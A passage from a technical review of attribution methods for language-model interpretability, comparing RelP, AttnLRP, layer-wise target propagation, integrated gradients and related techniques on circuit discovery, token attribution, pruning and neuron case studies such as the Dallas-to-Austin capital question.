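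IG with only a few steps along each component's own path would be another useful baseline. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with IG on subject–verb agreement, and Arora and colleagues made a similar comparison, but both groups ablated everything outside a circuit instead of patching single components. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction estimates the first term that AtP drops. It takes at least two backward passes per head and prompt, so it is much slower than RelP, but it might be worth using on a short list of heads.

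The correlations also apply only to the version of RelP that keeps the gradient through attention. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention weights, as do Li and Subramani, so their scores could agree with patching better or worse than the table suggests.

For models that are too large to patch completely, Kramár and colleagues propose a check that would also work with RelP. They set aside the components with the highest estimated effects and patch random subsets of the rest. If these patches change the output very little, they can put a statistical bound on the size of any effect the estimate missed.

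### Leaving out input tokens

An input token's relevance score can be compared with how far the output falls when that token alone is removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* uses this test to compare AttnLRP, which passes relevance through the softmax, with frozen attention, which passes it only through the values.

The paper first criticises AttnLRP's equal split for products because the result depends on how the factors are grouped. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the model computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule assigns 12 to the factor 4 and 6 each to 2 and 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the rule assigns 12 to the factor 2 and 6 each to 3 and 4. Both groupings compute the same function, and setting any one factor to zero removes the full 24 in either case.

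Achtibat and colleagues justified the equal split by Shapley values, which give each of two factors half the product. For three factors with a product of 24, however, the Shapley values are 8 each, and splitting in pairs gives neither these values nor the effects of removing each factor. Gradient times input gives each factor 24, which matches the effect of removing it, but the scores then add up to 72.

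The study shows that grouping can matter in a network, using a small classifier trained on handwritten digits that has attention without softmax. Without softmax, multiplying queries by keys first gives the same output as multiplying keys by values first. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and of about 0.07 and −0.07 with the effects of setting single pixels to zero. IG gave identical scores for both versions, but their correlation with these effects was −0.37, so a method that scores equivalent networks consistently is not necessarily accurate.

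Ordinary transformers don't allow this regrouping, because they apply a softmax to the query-key products before multiplying by the values. The example weakens the justification for AttnLRP's rule more than it shows an error in real attention layers. It hardly affects RelP, which uses the half rule only for the two factors of a gated MLP.

The paper's criticism of AttnLRP's softmax rule is more relevant to language models. It argues that AttnLRP gives relevance to inputs even when all the attention scores are near zero, but the rule multiplies by the score, so a score of zero gets no relevance. Its argument about linearisation is better. If two positions both have a score of 6, each gets a weight of 0.5. Lowering one score to 0 reduces that position's weight by 0.498, but the slope at 6 predicts a reduction of 1.5, which is three times its entire weight.

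The main test used versions of BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On SST, a dataset of short review sentences, the average correlation with the effects of removing single tokens was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer reviews in IMDB, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The correlation for IG was at or near zero on both datasets.

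The researchers then froze attention in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, freezing the last six gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than when all 12 were frozen. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this only for the middle layers, because freezing the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while freezing the first seven raised it to 0.30.

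For a second measure on the same models, the researchers removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and took the difference between the two curves. On SST, AttnLRP scored 0.83 and frozen attention 0.79, the reverse of their order on the first measure. On IMDB, where the researchers removed tokens in blocks of 16, frozen attention was ahead, 6.75 to 6.36.

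The exact single-token effects scored 0.78 and 3.14 on this measure, lower than either method. This can happen when tokens are redundant. If a review calls a film both "moving" and "brilliant", removing either word may change little, although removing both changes a lot. A method can therefore be good at predicting the effects of single removals but bad at choosing a set of tokens to remove, or the other way round.

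### Separate weights for values, queries, keys and gates

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP) lets users adjust how it treats attention. It starts from the vector that converts the final residual stream into the answer's logit, and passes this vector backward through the model with the normalisation frozen. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that arrives at that point. This is the unpaired score described earlier, with the arriving vector as the propagation coefficient, so LTP needs no patch input.

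At each attention head, the vector follows three paths, through the value, the query and the key, with weights that add up to 1. At each gated MLP, it follows two paths, through the gate and through the values that the gate multiplies, whose weights also add up to 1. The default weights are 0.5 for the value, 0.25 each for the query and the key, and 0.5 for each MLP path.

LTP takes the ordinary gradient through the softmax and uses the identity rule for the gate. With the default weights, its coefficients are therefore the same as AttnLRP's, apart from the small $\epsilon$. Putting all the weight on the value path gives frozen attention. RelP's ordinary gradient would correspond to a weight of 1 on each of the three attention paths, which LTP doesn't allow because the weights must add up to 1.

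As in AttnLRP, the softmax absorbs some relevance. On 200 factual prompts, it absorbed about 2.3% per layer, much less than the quarter of the output that disappeared in the toy head. But if each of 32 layers absorbed 2.3% of the relevance that reached it, about half would be lost before the embeddings.

For the main component test, LTP's researchers ranked all the attention heads and MLP neurons of a model. They then set the highest-ranked ones to zero, or kept only those and set the rest to zero. The score is the area under the curve of the answer's probability in the second case minus the area in the first, with the normal probability as 100. These are the totals for IOI:

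| Model | LTP | AtP | Attention magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.87 | 84.39 | 92.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 127.16 | 76.30 | 90.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.91 | 32.25 | 82.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 126.85 | 54.06 | 76.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 172.15 | 104.50 | 94.37 |
| GPT-2 large | 112.31 | 142.03 | 75.28 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, LTP does only slightly better than AtP, and both do worse than attention magnitude, a baseline that ranks heads by the size of their activations, without regard to the answer. The baseline also does best on Qwen3-4B. It may benefit from ranking only heads, which are far fewer than neurons and perform most of the computation in the known IOI circuit. On Known 1000, a set of factual sentences to complete, LTP scores 123.50 on Llama-3.1-8B, higher than AtP (81.39) and attention magnitude (92.77).

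These totals are hard to interpret because they can exceed 100. LTP's best components on Llama-3.1-8B raised the answer's probability to more than 140% of its normal value, and the probability fell again as components that work against the answer were added back. A faithful circuit would reproduce the model's probability, so a total of 172 is not necessarily better than one of 94, although it counts as better in the paper.

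LTP beat AtP on both tasks in all five models with gated MLPs, but lost to it on both in GPT-2 large, which has no gates. One would expect this pattern if AtP's main weakness in this test were counting gated products twice.

LTP's worse result in GPT-2 large is harder to reconcile with the IOI correlations, in which AtP failed completely on that model's MLP outputs. But the LTP test scores individual neurons instead of whole MLP outputs, and it ablates many components together instead of patching one. LTP also halves the score of every path through an attention layer's values, which RelP doesn't do. LTP's result therefore doesn't imply that RelP would also do worse, and none of the LTP paper's tests include RelP as a baseline.

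LTP also compares its scores directly with activation patching, for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 IOI prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two methods agreed on 14 of the top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and LTP's scores always had the right sign. In practice, one doesn't know in advance which heads those are. The comparison leaves out AtP, so it doesn't show whether 0.80 is an improvement on the ordinary gradient.

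### Whether relevance should pass through the softmax

LTP's adjustable weights allow a test of frozen attention on components. On Known 1000, component scores were best with about 80% of the weight on queries, keys and gates. The paper calls these the control pathways because they determine what gets through rather than carry the content. Scores for input tokens were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the content paths.

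On IOI, most of the benefit came from the gates. Putting 90% of the MLP weight on the gate and changing nothing else raised the total from the default's 87.74 to 153.37. But 153 is far above the normal probability, so it is doubtful that the improvement is real. Giving keys more weight than queries also helped, but raised the total only to 101.98. Shifting weight between the value path and the other two attention paths never helped. The total fell to 54.07 with nothing on the value path and to 29.14 with everything on it. The last setting, frozen attention, did about as badly as ranking components by their raw gradients (30.95).

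Frozen attention predicted the effects of removing single tokens better than AttnLRP in BERT, but was by far the worst attention setting for finding components in Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the reason could be that the first test scored tokens and the second scored components. Frozen attention can still send relevance to "Mary" through the name movers' values, but it misses the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries. This omission matters much more when scoring components than when scoring tokens, at least on tasks like IOI.

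This can't explain everything, because frozen attention also did worse on input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. On IMDB reviews, LTP's total fell 26%, from 38.26 with the default weights to 28.37 with all the attention weight on values. The drop for components on IOI was 67%. In BERT, frozen attention did slightly better on IMDB.

The metrics clearly matter too. On SST, AttnLRP did worse than frozen attention on single removals but better on cumulative removals, and LTP's tests are also cumulative. But in BERT, frozen attention did better on IMDB even with cumulative removals, so the model probably matters as well.

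Arras and colleagues provide more evidence for this. They checked whether each method gave high relevance to the subject of a sentence when explaining the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. The subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in these shares of cases:

| Model | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 |
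| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 |

Frozen attention worked better in GPT-2, while AttnLRP worked better in BERT and Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their test measures whether a method assigns relevance to the word that should determine the verb, which may not be the word the model relied on. The results still show that a finding for one model family may not hold for another.

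The choice between AttnLRP and frozen attention may matter less in other settings. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 mistakes that language models made on realistic benchmarks for tasks such as following instructions and writing code. Changing the input tokens that either method ranked highest corrected all 60 mistakes. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with frozen attention.

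LTP's results are more relevant to circuits because they concern components, and they are evidence against freezing attention on tasks that depend on where heads attend. But they come from ablating many components at once, and they don't include the ordinary gradient that RelP used on IOI. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) adds another option, a softmax rule that conserves relevance by dividing it in proportion to the attention weights. A direct test would score the same heads with all four treatments and compare each set of scores with activation patching, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did for AtP and RelP.

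## Ablating everything outside the circuit

Accurate estimates of individual effects don't guarantee a good circuit, so both groups that developed RelP also tested whole circuits on subject–verb agreement by ablating everything outside the circuit.

After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". After the patch input, "The parent", the order should reverse. The score to trace is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Harder prompts put other words between the subject and the verb. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to be "does" even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. All prompts of one type follow the same template, so the subject is always at the same position and one can score each unit separately at each position.

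### Features and neurons in Pythia-70M

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, using three templates. Their units were SAE features from an earlier study of the same task by Marks and colleagues. For comparison, they built circuits from individual neurons. They scored every unit once with RelP and once with ten-step IG, kept the units above a threshold, and set the others to their mean activations.

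About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. In the test of completeness, ablating a few features badly damaged the model's performance, while it took hundreds of neurons to do the same damage.

RelP and IG gave feature circuits of about the same faithfulness, though RelP took one backward pass and IG took ten steps. RelP did better than IG on neurons. The experiment therefore shows that RelP can replace ten-step IG on this task. It doesn't show that replacing IG requires the LRP rules, because it leaves out AtP, which takes as little compute as RelP.

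The numbers also make the comparison between features and neurons look clearer than it is. Like attribution graphs, the feature circuits can include error nodes for what the trained features miss. Each error node counts as one unit, but it is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a single neuron. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance collapsed. Removing the error nodes of the attention layers and MLPs did less harm, and RelP's feature circuits were then more faithful than IG's.

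### Better units and better scores

Arora and colleagues argue that much of the gap between features and neurons comes from the choice of neurons. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output coordinates, after the final projection back to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP activations, the hidden values before that projection.

Suppose one hidden neuron detects plural subjects and adds (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) to the residual stream when active. A circuit of MLP activations can include this neuron as a single unit. A circuit of MLP outputs needs all four coordinates, each of which also includes the other neurons' contributions. The hidden values are natural units because the activation function applies to each one separately, while nothing comparable singles out the output coordinates.

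Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on four agreement templates, with 300 prompt pairs for finding the circuits and 40 others for testing them. They first scored every type of unit with ten-step IG. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, even though each layer has 14,336 activations and only 4,096 output coordinates. They found a similar factor in Gemma 2 2B. LRP does not explain this gain, since both types of unit were scored with IG.

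With IG, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. Replacing IG with RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0. RelP also improved faithfulness for MLP outputs and the residual stream. It helped only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and not at all for those trained on the residual stream.

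In both models, RelP's advantage over IG was clearer for neurons than for SAE features. One reason may be that IG's feature circuits were already good, which left less room for improvement. The two studies also used different versions of RelP, since Arora and colleagues freeze the attention weights.

Freezing the attention patterns seems to have done little harm, since the circuits did well when tested on the original model. But agreement is probably an easy case for frozen attention, because the singular and plural prompts have the same structure and the heads can attend to the same positions in both. IOI would be a harder test of freezing.

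The 200 neurons are also just part of the mechanism. The test ablates only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads keep running. The ablated neurons are fixed at their average activations, so they still supply whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The result shows that about 200 neurons carry nearly all of what the MLPs contribute to the choice between singular and plural.

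The neurons look plausible. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition after it, they mostly found middle-layer neurons that respond to a noun's grammatical number. One neuron in layer 17, for example, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, they found neurons in very late layers that respond to the grammatical number of the coming verb.

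They then repeated the comparison without patch inputs, using a baseline of zero for both methods. MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG. This was true whether they set the ablated neurons to their means or to zero. The setting is meant to resemble real data, but it is easier because the prompts still came from templates and the traced score was still the difference between two verb forms, which required knowing the wrong answer in advance.

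### Removing edges between neurons

For the edge test, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt and scored the connections between them in three ways: IG with ten steps, RelP with total effects, and RelP with direct effects. They then applied a threshold to the edges and dropped disconnected neurons, as described earlier.

RelP with direct effects did best on both faithfulness and completeness. It reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, which the paper describes as 10% of the candidates. But 1,000 neurons form only 499,500 pairs, so 100,000 edges are about 20%. The real share must be higher, because two neurons in the same layer can't feed each other. The 10% may come from dividing by all 1,000,000 ordered pairs, including those that would run backward through the model.

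Whichever figure one uses, a circuit with 100,000 edges is much too large for a person to read. The result mainly supports using direct effects to rank edges.

It's less clear how strictly the test checks individual edges. The paper's formula for ablation only sets neurons to their means. If the edge test does only this, a removed edge stays active as long as the neurons at both ends are kept. The edge scores then affect the result only by determining which neurons are kept. A more direct check would patch a sample of single edges and compare the effects with RelP's scores.

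The IG baseline could also have been stronger. The version used for edges, from Hanna and colleagues, multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Suppose a component's activation rises by 0.1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 5, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 1. Hanna and colleagues' version gives 3 × 1 = 3. Conductance, an older variant that Arora and colleagues call arguably the most principled, multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The two agree only if the activation changes by about the same amount in every step.

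### Scores on a common benchmark

Agreement is a single narrow task, so results on a shared benchmark would be better evidence. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) has a part for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and ARC, which has easy and hard school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the benchmark only uses a model on tasks that the model gets right at least 75% of the time.

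Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds nine circuits from the ranking, with 0.1% to 50% of all edges. It replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from the patch input and measures faithfulness. Two numbers summarise the results. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges and $f$ is its faithfulness, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

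CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far they are from reproducing the model, so its ideal is 0. The two can rank methods differently. If one method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size and another's had 0.9, the first would have the better CPR (1.5 against 0.9) and the second the better CMD (0.1 against 0.5). CMD is the better measure if the aim is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

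Both measures give little weight to small circuits. A method would get a CMD of 0.05 if its circuits recovered none of the model's performance with less than 5% of the edges and matched the model perfectly above that. That is an excellent score, yet most researchers want circuits with less than 5% of the edges. Differences of a few hundredths in CMD can therefore hide large differences between methods at those sizes.

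Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 8B tasks. They report only CMD:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
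| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG on activations blends the internal activations of the two prompts instead of their embeddings. In the table, RelP only ties with plain EAP on average, and before rounding it is slightly worse, at 0.084 against 0.080. These results don't support the paper's claim that RelP is the best-performing attribution method on the benchmark. RelP has the best score outright only on the hard part of ARC, while EAP does better on multiple-choice questions and easy ARC.

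Even the tie may make RelP look better than it is. Arora and colleagues used its backward pass in both EAP and EAP-IG, and report the better result without saying which version produced it. If it was the EAP-IG version, RelP took several passes and lost its advantage in compute.

These scores appear to be for edges, because the paper concludes from them that RelP works well for edges between larger parts of a model. It gives no separate RelP result for nodes. Ranking nodes with AtP gives a much worse average CMD of 0.45, partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

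If RelP froze the attention weights, its score on IOI is surprisingly good, because the smaller circuits would then leave out all edges into queries and keys. Either Llama 3.1 8B depends on these edges much less than GPT-2 small does, or this run treated attention differently. The paper doesn't describe the experiment in enough detail to tell which.

Llama 3.1 8B also leaves little room for improvement on the easier tasks. Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.15 for EAP and 0.02 for EAP-IG on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Testing RelP in that setting would better show whether it can fix EAP's errors in a single pass.

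### A related method with a softmax correction

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, tested a method close to LRP on all the benchmark's models. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass of EAP in three ways. It freezes the denominators in normalisation, as RelP does, halves the gradient at gates and at both matrix products in attention, as AttnLRP does, and treats softmax in a new way.

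This last change deals with a problem that Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The first two positions each get a weight of about 0.495. Lowering one of their scores hardly changes the output, because softmax moves the weight to the other position, which has the same value. The gradient for each score is therefore only about 0.005. But lowering both scores moves weight to the third position and reduces the output.

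GIM therefore recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which halves all the scores. The third position's weight rises from 0.009 to 0.063, and the gradients for the other two scores grow severalfold. The forward pass stays the same. The aim is to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together, whereas AtP and activation patching handle one change at a time.

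GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP, but it did about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is especially good at telling edges that help the answer from edges that hurt it. This matters for CPR, which ranks edges by signed scores, but not for CMD, which ranks them by absolute scores. A CPR above 2 also means that the circuits on average produced more than twice the model's own logit difference, so they are good at the task but don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

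To see which change mattered most, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time in a less compute-intensive test on input tokens. The test measures how much removing the top-ranked tokens lowers the prediction. On yes/no questions with Gemma 2 2B, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.09 without the halving, to 0.37 without frozen normalisation and to 0.53 without the softmax change. The softmax change usually mattered least on other models and datasets too. The two rules that GIM shares with LRP therefore seem to matter most, at least for input tokens. However, freezing normalisation lowered the score on several datasets with Qwen2.5-3B.

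GIM's results don't apply directly to RelP, because GIM keeps the ordinary gradient through activation functions, where RelP uses the identity rule, and treats attention differently from both versions of RelP. But the results suggest that CPR would be worth measuring for RelP, since CMD wouldn't show an advantage in the signs of scores.

### Choosing edges after scoring them

Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in the benchmark's 2025 shared task, none of them based on LRP. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

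Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, edge pruning (which learns which edges to keep through training) and two versions of EAP-IG. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. Their CMD on the same task was 0.03, no better than EAP's.

Nikankin and colleagues still scored edges with EAP-IG but changed how they selected them. They recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores had unstable signs. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value. On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, CPR rose from 2.08 to 2.39, while CMD stayed at 0.01. But on multiple-choice questions with the same model, CMD got much worse, rising from 0.14 to 0.45.

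Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from the embeddings to the logits instead of edges. Their method worked well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but much worse on the same task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a CMD of 0.57.

The techniques for averaging scores and choosing edges need only a list of edge scores, so they should also work with RelP. They also complicate comparisons between scoring methods, because how a circuit is built from the scores can change the result as much as the choice between EAP and RelP did on Llama 3.1 8B.

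### Pruning weights

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) used LRP to remove parts of a model permanently. Their circuit is what remains after they set the least relevant weights, neurons or heads to zero. The circuit is the same for every prompt and token position, whereas the agreement circuits treat one neuron at two positions as two units.

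They computed relevance with AttnLRP and the epsilon-rule. A weight's relevance is the amount that flows back through it. In the earlier example of a neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1, the weights get relevances of 6 and −1. Averaging each weight's relevance over many prompts shows which weights matter for the task.

They tested this on IOI in OPT-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, with six sets of 128 prompts. They removed more and more of the model and recorded its accuracy on the task. The baselines were gradients, neuron activations and Wanda, an existing pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of its input. Wanda would give scores of 6 and 1 to the two weights above, even if the neuron had no effect on the answer.

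With the best setting for each method, LRP and Wanda both found much smaller circuits of weights than gradients and activations did, and LRP's were the smallest. LRP and gradients ranked weights across the whole model, while Wanda removed the same share from every row of a weight matrix, so part of the difference between LRP and Wanda may come from where each method was allowed to prune. Removing whole neurons and heads gave larger circuits than removing single weights.

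The advantage over gradients is consistent with the other evidence for LRP, but the study doesn't include EAP or RelP. It measures accuracy, so a circuit can score well without reproducing the model's behaviour, as with CPR.

LRP had no such advantage when the aim was to shrink a model for general use. Removing half of Llama 2 7B's weights raised its perplexity from 5.48 to 7.14 with LRP and to 6.94 with Wanda. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On TinyLlama, LRP did better than Wanda only when it averaged over 8,192 samples instead of 128. LRP's scores depend on the output being explained, which probably makes them more useful for a specific task but noisier for text in general.

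Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues also removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, as in a test of completeness. They looked for neurons with high relevance on 93 prompts that had led OPT-125M to write highly toxic text, but low relevance on ordinary text. Removing 100 of these neurons, about 0.3% of the MLP neurons, made the responses less toxic on average without raising perplexity. The detailed results are for the same 93 prompts used to choose the neurons, so they don't show how well the change works on new prompts.

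### Different ablations and redundant circuits

The measured quality of a circuit depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after plural subjects and 1 after singular ones, and the prompt has a plural subject. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 2, which favours neither verb form. Replacing its activation with the one from the patch input, which has a singular subject, sets it to 1. This supports the wrong verb form, so the circuit has to counteract misleading information. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, a value it never has on these prompts.

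The benchmark always tests circuits with activations from the patch input, but one can compute EAP scores either for that replacement or for the mean. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD was 0.03 with scores computed for the patch input and 0.29 with scores computed for the mean. Evidently, different edges can matter under different kinds of ablation.

Arora and colleagues are also inconsistent about the ablation in their agreement tests, which they describe as mean ablation in the main text but as using activations from the patch input in an appendix. The comparison between RelP and IG probably still holds, since both went through the same test. The figure of 200 neurons is less certain, because the number needed could differ between the two kinds of ablation.

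A circuit with perfect scores may not be the only one. Suppose three neurons carry the same information, and the model gives the right answer as long as any two of them are active. A circuit with the first two neurons has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, since removing both leaves only one active neuron. The other two pairs get the same scores, though each of the three circuits leaves out a neuron that matters as much as the two it includes.

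Redundancy of some kind seems common in language models. Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient under one kind of ablation, but not that another method or set of prompts would lead to the same circuit. Methods with similar scores can select quite different components.

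## Case studies of circuits found with relevance

A circuit can score well on faithfulness without showing how the model performs the task. In case studies, researchers also work out what the traced parts seem to do, change those parts, and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already studied it in a Claude model with attribution graphs and found groups of features for both steps. Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether they could find similar groups among ordinary neurons.

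They traced the sum of the five largest next-token logits with unpaired RelP and kept the neurons whose relevance was at least 0.5% of that sum. This left 257 neurons. Their shares must add up to more than 128%, which is possible because the same relevance can be counted in several layers.

The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand, each in a different layer. These neurons had appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, so they did not seem specific to the question. Subtracting mean activations before scoring might have removed them automatically.

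Even 257 neurons are too many to interpret one by one, so the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The descriptions came from earlier work, in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and a second model checked which one best predicted the neuron's activations.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Notes on the neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
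|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas | yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | | yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | some specific to English, some multilingual | no |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | one for Washington, D.C. | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | all descriptions include "capital" | yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 | one for words ending in "un" | yes |

Each group was tested by steering, which multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. The model's outputs changed in ways that fitted the groups' names. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

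The state group had no such effect, although it is one of the two largest groups. The model may not need the word "state" here, since "capital" and "Dallas" are probably enough to suggest Austin. The top answer is also a coarse measure, because Austin could lose much of its probability and still come first.

The evidence is somewhat weaker because the researchers chose a factor for each group. A factor of −4 flips the sign of a neuron's activation and makes it four times as large, which may never happen in normal use. The evidence would be stronger if simply removing a group changed the answer.

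A test of a single neuron is more convincing. Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 had the highest relevance in the "say a capital" group. The researchers scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in their dataset, which ask about different cities. In most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The state is the result of the first step, so the model seems to have computed it and to depend on this neuron to get from the state to the capital.

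The weakest part of the study is the selection of the 23 neurons. Arora and colleagues find it striking that their groups match the categories from the Claude study, but they knew these categories when they chose the neurons. Anyone looking for six known categories among 257 described neurons has a good chance of finding them. Steering shows that most of the chosen groups matter, but the other 234 neurons could be doing something that doesn't fit the proposed explanation.

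Descriptions are also an unreliable basis for choosing neurons. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose relevance depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each digit. One matters mainly when the sum ends in 7, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents and history. The only hint of its role is that the example years end in 7. Someone choosing neurons by description would probably have missed most of these neurons.

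A search through so many neurons can turn up patterns by chance, so the researchers repeated it for remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, no neuron came close to separating the sums by remainder, so the last-digit neurons are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Automatic groups and descriptions

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues replace the manual grouping with an algorithm that groups neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. For each prompt, a neuron gets one list of scores for each input token's contribution to its activation, and another for its contribution to each of the five largest logits.

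The algorithm compares two neurons on both lists. Let $a$ be the similarity of their inputs and $c$ that of their effects on the output, with negative values set to zero. The combined similarity is the harmonic mean,

$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c},$$

averaged over the prompts in which both neurons appear. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens ($a = 0.9$) but have different effects ($c = 0.1$) get only 0.18. An ordinary average would give 0.5 and might put them in the same group.

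A standard clustering method then forms the groups, but the researchers set the number of groups by hand, choosing 64 for the state capitals. Almost no pairs of neurons in the same group pushed all the logits in opposite directions, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a simpler method. The groups still overlap. Their silhouette score was 0.19, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and about 0 means overlapping ones.

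The input lists also leave out the start-of-text token, which receives most of the input relevance in later layers. The comparison for late neurons therefore uses only the smaller part of their input relevance.

Language models write one description of each group's inputs and another of its effects. The researchers rate a description by having a model predict the group's scores from it, then correlating the predictions with the actual scores. They compared the models' descriptions with an expert's for eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. The expert's and the models' descriptions did about equally well on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), and the models' did better on effects (0.81 against 0.65).

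This comparison favours the model, because it got the best of 20 attempts. The same model also wrote and scored the descriptions of effects, so it may be better at using its own wording than a person's.

Setting whole groups to zero tests the descriptions better. The table shows the probability of the right capital, then the probability of the state's name, for questions about cities in three states.

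| Group set to zero | Austin / Texas | Sacramento / California | Atlanta / Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | at most 0.2% / 93.4% | at most 0.5% / 87.1% | at most 0.2% / 96.5% |
| "state name bias" | 94.1% / 0.5% | 74.2% / 1.7% | 43.6% / 34.0% |
| the group for the city and state | 52.7% / 3.4% | 89.1% / 0.9% | 5.5% / 75.8% |

Without any change, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Judging by the groups that had no effect, it normally gives "Sacramento" about 94% and gets the third question wrong, with about 63% for "Georgia" and 34% for "Atlanta".

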